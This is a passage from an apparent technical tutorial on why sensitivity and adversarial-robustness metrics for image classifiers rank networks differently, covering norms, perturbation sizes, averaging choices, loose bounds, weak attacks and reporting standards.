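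The measurements are much closer to the prediction than these limits. Fawzi and colleagues tested four convolutional networks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, using subspaces with a quarter to a hundredth of the input dimension. The average required length was 1.00 to 1.10 times the predicted length. This supports the rule for subspaces of moderate size, but their table contains no result for a single random direction.

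A factor of √d doesn't change how a metric ranks networks with the same number of inputs, because it multiplies every network's distance by the same amount. If random and worst-case distances rank two such networks differently, their boundaries probably curve differently, or random noise reaches other classes first. When metrics of output change disagree, the usual reason is that the networks' Jacobians differ in effective rank. For example, a Jacobian with singular values 3 and 0 has a higher spectral norm than one with singular values 2.5 and 2.5 (3 against 2.5), but a lower Frobenius norm (3 against 3.54).

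Realistic disturbances can also reverse a ranking. Co, Muñoz-González and Lupu (2019), in *Sensitivity of Deep Convolutional Networks to Gabor Noise*, tested ImageNet classifiers with random pixel noise and with Gabor noise, which consists of wavy stripes. They applied 1,000 patterns of each kind to 5,000 images, changing each pixel by at most 12 on a scale from 0 to 255. For each pattern, they computed the largest change in any output, averaged over images, and the share of images whose predicted class changed. The table gives medians over patterns.

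| Network | Output change, random noise | Output change, Gabor noise | Class changed, random noise | Class changed, Gabor noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 19.3% | 37.7% | 25.8% | 46.8% |
| VGG-19 | 13.9% | 39.1% | 21.0% | 55.5% |

ResNet-50 is more sensitive than VGG-19 to random noise but less sensitive to Gabor noise. Both tests use the same networks, images and maximum pixel change, so the pattern of the noise must cause the reversal. Under Gabor noise, VGG-19 is more sensitive by almost nine percentage points when measured by the predicted class, but by only 1.4 when measured by the output change, so the evidence from the predicted class is stronger.

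### Size

A derivative can be large because of ripples that are too small to matter. The function

f(x) = x + 0.01 sin(1000x)

has a slope of 1 + 10 cos(1000x), which peaks at 11. When x moves by 0.5, however, the output moves by between 0.48 and 0.52, because the ripple can contribute at most 0.02. The function 3x has a slope of only 3 but moves by 1.5. By peak slope f is the more sensitive function, and by its response to a step of 0.5 it is the less sensitive one. For steps longer than 0.01, 3x always moves further.

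Testing f with noise of several sizes reveals the ripple. The test measures the RMS output change, averaged over x, as a multiple of the noise's standard deviation. For f, this ratio falls from 7.1 at a standard deviation of 0.0001 to 1.4 at 0.01 and 1.0 at 0.1. For 3x, it is 3 at every noise size.

Trained classifiers swap ranks in the same way. Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, attacked CIFAR-10 networks under three different limits on how much any pixel value could change. The table gives the percentage of test images that each network misclassified under attack.

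| Training method | Limit 1/255 | Limit 4/255 | Limit 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 38 | 68 | 92 |
| Margin regularisation with adversarial training | 42 | 63 | 84 |
| Robust loss | 43 | 57 | 73 |
| Margin regularisation for several norms | 54 | 74 | 91 |

Adversarial training goes from first place to last, and all three limits are within the range researchers commonly use. Risse and colleagues also prove that for any two sets of perturbation sizes with no sizes in common, one can construct a data distribution and two classifiers where one classifier is better at every size in the first set and the other is better at every size in the second.

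The choice of norm can also change which classifier appears more sensitive. Suppose two linear classifiers have a margin of 1 and weights (2, 0) and (1.3, 1.3). Their adversarial distances are 0.50 and 0.54 when measured by Euclidean length, but 0.50 and 0.38 when measured by the largest change to either input.

*Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 defended networks on CIFAR-10 and ten on ImageNet. Of the CIFAR-10 networks, 17 moved at least five places in the ranking when the permitted Euclidean length of the perturbation varied. The correlation of 0.9485 in the GREAT Score study seems to conflict with this, but that study compared only two fairly close lengths and took all its networks from a ranking for Euclidean perturbations. *Adversarial Frontiers* covered a wider range of lengths and included networks trained against several kinds of perturbation.

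One recommendation is to use the whole robustness curve, which avoids choosing a single perturbation size. Networks are ranked by the area under the curve, divided by the area for an ideal defence that combines the best result on each image. However, the area under a curve of robust accuracy equals the mean adversarial distance, with misclassified images counted as zero, so a few images far from the decision boundary can raise the index a lot.

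### Inputs and how to summarise them

Suppose one network has Jacobian norms of 1, 1, 1 and 9 at four inputs, and another has a norm of 4 at each. The first network has the lower mean (3 against 4) but the higher maximum (9 against 4). Listing the norms for individual inputs shows that the two metrics disagree because the first network is more sensitive than the second at only one input.

Switching from the mean to the median reverses one of the rankings in Co and colleagues' results. Averaged over images, Gabor noise changed VGG-19's outputs slightly more than ResNet-50's, but for the median image it changed them less (34.2 per cent for VGG-19 and 34.8 per cent for ResNet-50). Under random noise, the median image never changed class in either network, so comparing medians would not show the difference between them.

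Zhang and colleagues' two averages of the Fisher eigenvalue also disagree only because they summarise the same eigenvalues differently. For ResNet18 and ViT-B-16, the mean eigenvalue agrees with the Lipschitz constant, and the mean reciprocal agrees with the Carlini–Wagner attack. Because the result depends on the choice of average, agreement with an attack is not enough to show that the Fisher matrix itself predicts the attack's success.

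Small samples can also change how networks rank. Zhang and colleagues' success rates are consistent with samples of 66 to 84 images per network (94.81 per cent is 73 of 77, for example, and 96.97 per cent is 64 of 66). If these counts are right, PGD failed on four images with DenseNet121 and two with ViT-B-16, so ViT-B-16's last place could easily be chance. The gap between ResNet18 and ViT-B-16 under the Carlini–Wagner attack is better supported, since the attack succeeded on about 17 of 74 images with ResNet18 and 26 of 66 with ViT-B-16.

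The correlation between AutoAttack's rankings on test images and on generated ones is low, at 0.73, probably in part because the images differ, but chance must also contribute. Li and colleagues used 500 generated images, and eight of the 17 networks scored between 85 and 88 per cent on them, with a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points for each score.

When each network is tested only on the images it classifies correctly, the test images differ between networks. Su and colleagues checked whether this affected their results by repeating their attacks on the 327 images that all 18 networks classified correctly. The trends were the same, so differences in the images do not explain them.

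### Loose bounds

A guarantee might show that network A's adversarial distance is at least 0.2 and network B's at least 0.3, while attacks show that the distances are at most 0.9 and 0.5. B is then more robust according to the guarantees, and A according to the attacks. Neither ranking is proved, because the ranges of possible distances overlap.

The architectural ranking in Zhang and colleagues' study is based on bounds that are products over layers, but it uses no trained weights. Networks with more layers or blocks in the product rank lower. DenseNet121 has 59, VGG16 has 16, and ResNet18 and ViT-B-16 have 12 each. VGG16 therefore ranks second to last, although it ranks first on every measured metric. Products of layer norms can be wrong by many orders of magnitude even when they use the trained weights, so the number of factors alone is weak evidence of which network is more robust.

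Weak attacks can also make metrics disagree, because they underestimate a network's sensitivity. Huang and colleagues tested 42 image encoders, which are pretrained networks that turn an image into a list of features, each with a linear classifier on top. For ViT-B/16, 60.1 per cent of correctly classified images kept their class under PGD with 10 steps, but 8.4 per cent did with 200 steps. For DINO ViT-S/16, the share fell by 2.0 percentage points between 10 and 200 steps. Across the 42 encoders, the 10-step result had a rank correlation of −0.006 with the later loss, so it did not predict which encoders would lose the most.

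Running 200 steps on every encoder took 41 GPU-hours, compared with about two for 10 steps. Huang and colleagues therefore looked for a sign in the 10-step attack that a longer one might lower the margin further. They define drift as how much further the 10-step attack lowers the margin than a single gradient step does, divided by the drop that the gradient predicts. If the margin is linear within the permitted distance, one step already finds the worst change and the drift is zero. A high drift means that the margin is curved and more steps may lower it further.

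The median drift had a rank correlation of 0.81 with the later loss of robustness, compared with 0.58 without the normalisation. Seventeen encoders lost at least 20 percentage points under the longer attack. The 11 encoders with the highest drift were all among these 17, while choosing 11 by their 10-step robustness found five of the 17, about as many as a random choice would. Drift is a good way to decide which networks need the long attack, but it doesn't replace it.

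Guarantees and attack results can agree when the bounds are tight and both use the same radius. Xu and Sivaranjani compared a normally trained network with one trained with a Jacobian penalty. At each of eight radii from 1/256 to 1/2, they computed a local Lipschitz bound and the failure rate under a PGD attack of the same radius. The two measures agreed, but two networks are too few to show how well the bounds would rank a larger group.

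### Units and parameterisation

Comparing networks that take images of different sizes requires a common unit of perturbation. Su and colleagues divided the Euclidean length of each perturbation by the number of pixels. But if every pixel changes by the same amount, Euclidean length grows only with the square root of the number of pixels, so dividing by the full number makes networks that take smaller images look more robust. A network for images 128 pixels wide would look 1.75 times as robust as one for images 224 pixels wide, even if both tolerated the same change in every pixel. Dividing by the square root of the number of pixels would avoid this.

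Attacks with the same ε can also differ greatly in strength. In *Representational Geometry as a Diagnostic for Adversarial Robustness*, Ismalej, Cloninger and Mishne (2026) trained small networks on MNIST against three single-step attacks. They measured how much accuracy each defence lost under its own attack, and how far attacks moved an image's representation in the last hidden layer relative to the distances between clean images. The two metrics ranked the defences in opposite orders. The networks trained against the attack called ℓ∞ lost the least accuracy but had the largest relative movements.

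The formulas of the three attacks explain much of the disagreement. In the running example, the gradient of the logit difference is (2, −1). The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) changes every input by ε, which lowers the logit difference by 3ε. The ℓ∞ attack scales the gradient until its largest entry is ε, so it changes the second input by only ε/2 and lowers the logit difference by 2.5ε. The ℓ₂ attack scales the gradient to length ε, which lowers the logit difference by 2.24ε. With 784 pixels, the gaps between the attacks can be much larger. At the same ε, an undefended network lost 23.2 percentage points of accuracy under FGSM but only 5.5 under the ℓ∞ attack, which was the one used to test the networks with the best accuracy result.

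Ismalej and colleagues also report results with FGSM as the common attack, at the largest perturbation size.

| Training | Accuracy lost (percentage points) | Movement of the representation |
|---|---|---|
| None against attacks | 85.6 | 0.414 |
| Against the ℓ∞ attack | 72.1 | 0.300 |
| Against FGSM | 32.6 | 0.206 |

Here the two metrics agree, which suggests that the opposite rankings came mainly from the unequal tests. However, a network can in principle keep its accuracy while its representations change.

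For metrics based on weights, the equivalent check is the rescaling of neighbouring layers that changes raw sharpness but not the function.

### Errors and different questions

Some disagreements disappear once someone corrects a mistake, such as a loose bound, mismatched units, too small a sample, a misprint or a misread scale. A high CLEVER score originally meant high robustness, but the CLEVER column in Zhang and colleagues' table contains a gradient norm, so a high value means high sensitivity. Reading it the original way would reverse the ranking. In another comparison, they print values of 0.02 before adversarial training and 2.02 after it, but report a reduction of 42.61 per cent. The first value was probably 3.52, which would give that reduction.

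Simple arithmetic can expose such errors. A table caption in the GREAT Score paper gives a rank correlation of 0.872 for five ImageNet networks, but Spearman's rho for five items is always a multiple of 0.1 when there are no ties. The correlation calculated from the scores in the table is 0.6, which matches the value in the text.

Other disagreements remain after every correction because the metrics measure different things. VGG-19 is less sensitive than ResNet-50 to random pixel noise but more sensitive to striped noise. A network can be the best at a limit of 1/255 and the worst at 8/255. Which ranking is right depends on the disturbances the network will encounter, so more computation won't settle it.

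Whether a disagreement caused by output scale matters depends on how the outputs are used. If only the predicted class matters, the scale of the logits is arbitrary and a ranking that depends on it is misleading. But if a hospital sends every case with a probability below 90 per cent to a doctor, a change in probability can affect whether a doctor sees the case, even when the predicted class stays the same. The sensitivity of the probabilities is then the right thing to measure.

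### What to report with a sensitivity value

A reader can run these tests only if the report contains enough detail. It should state:

- what was perturbed, in which units and after which preprocessing
- the size of the perturbation, the norm, and whether the directions were random, worst-case or realistic
- which output the metric uses, including any temperature or other rescaling
- which inputs and how many, whether misclassified ones were left out, and how the values were summarised
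- whether the value is exact, an estimate, an upper bound or a lower bound, with the number of samples or attack steps
- what the value was divided by, if anything, and whether a high value means high or low sensitivity
- how many networks were trained with different random seeds, and how much the value varied between them

A complete statement for the running example could be: "At the input (1, 1), independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.1 in each coordinate changes the logits by an RMS Euclidean distance of 0.224, calculated from the exact Jacobian without normalisation. The margin at this input is 1."
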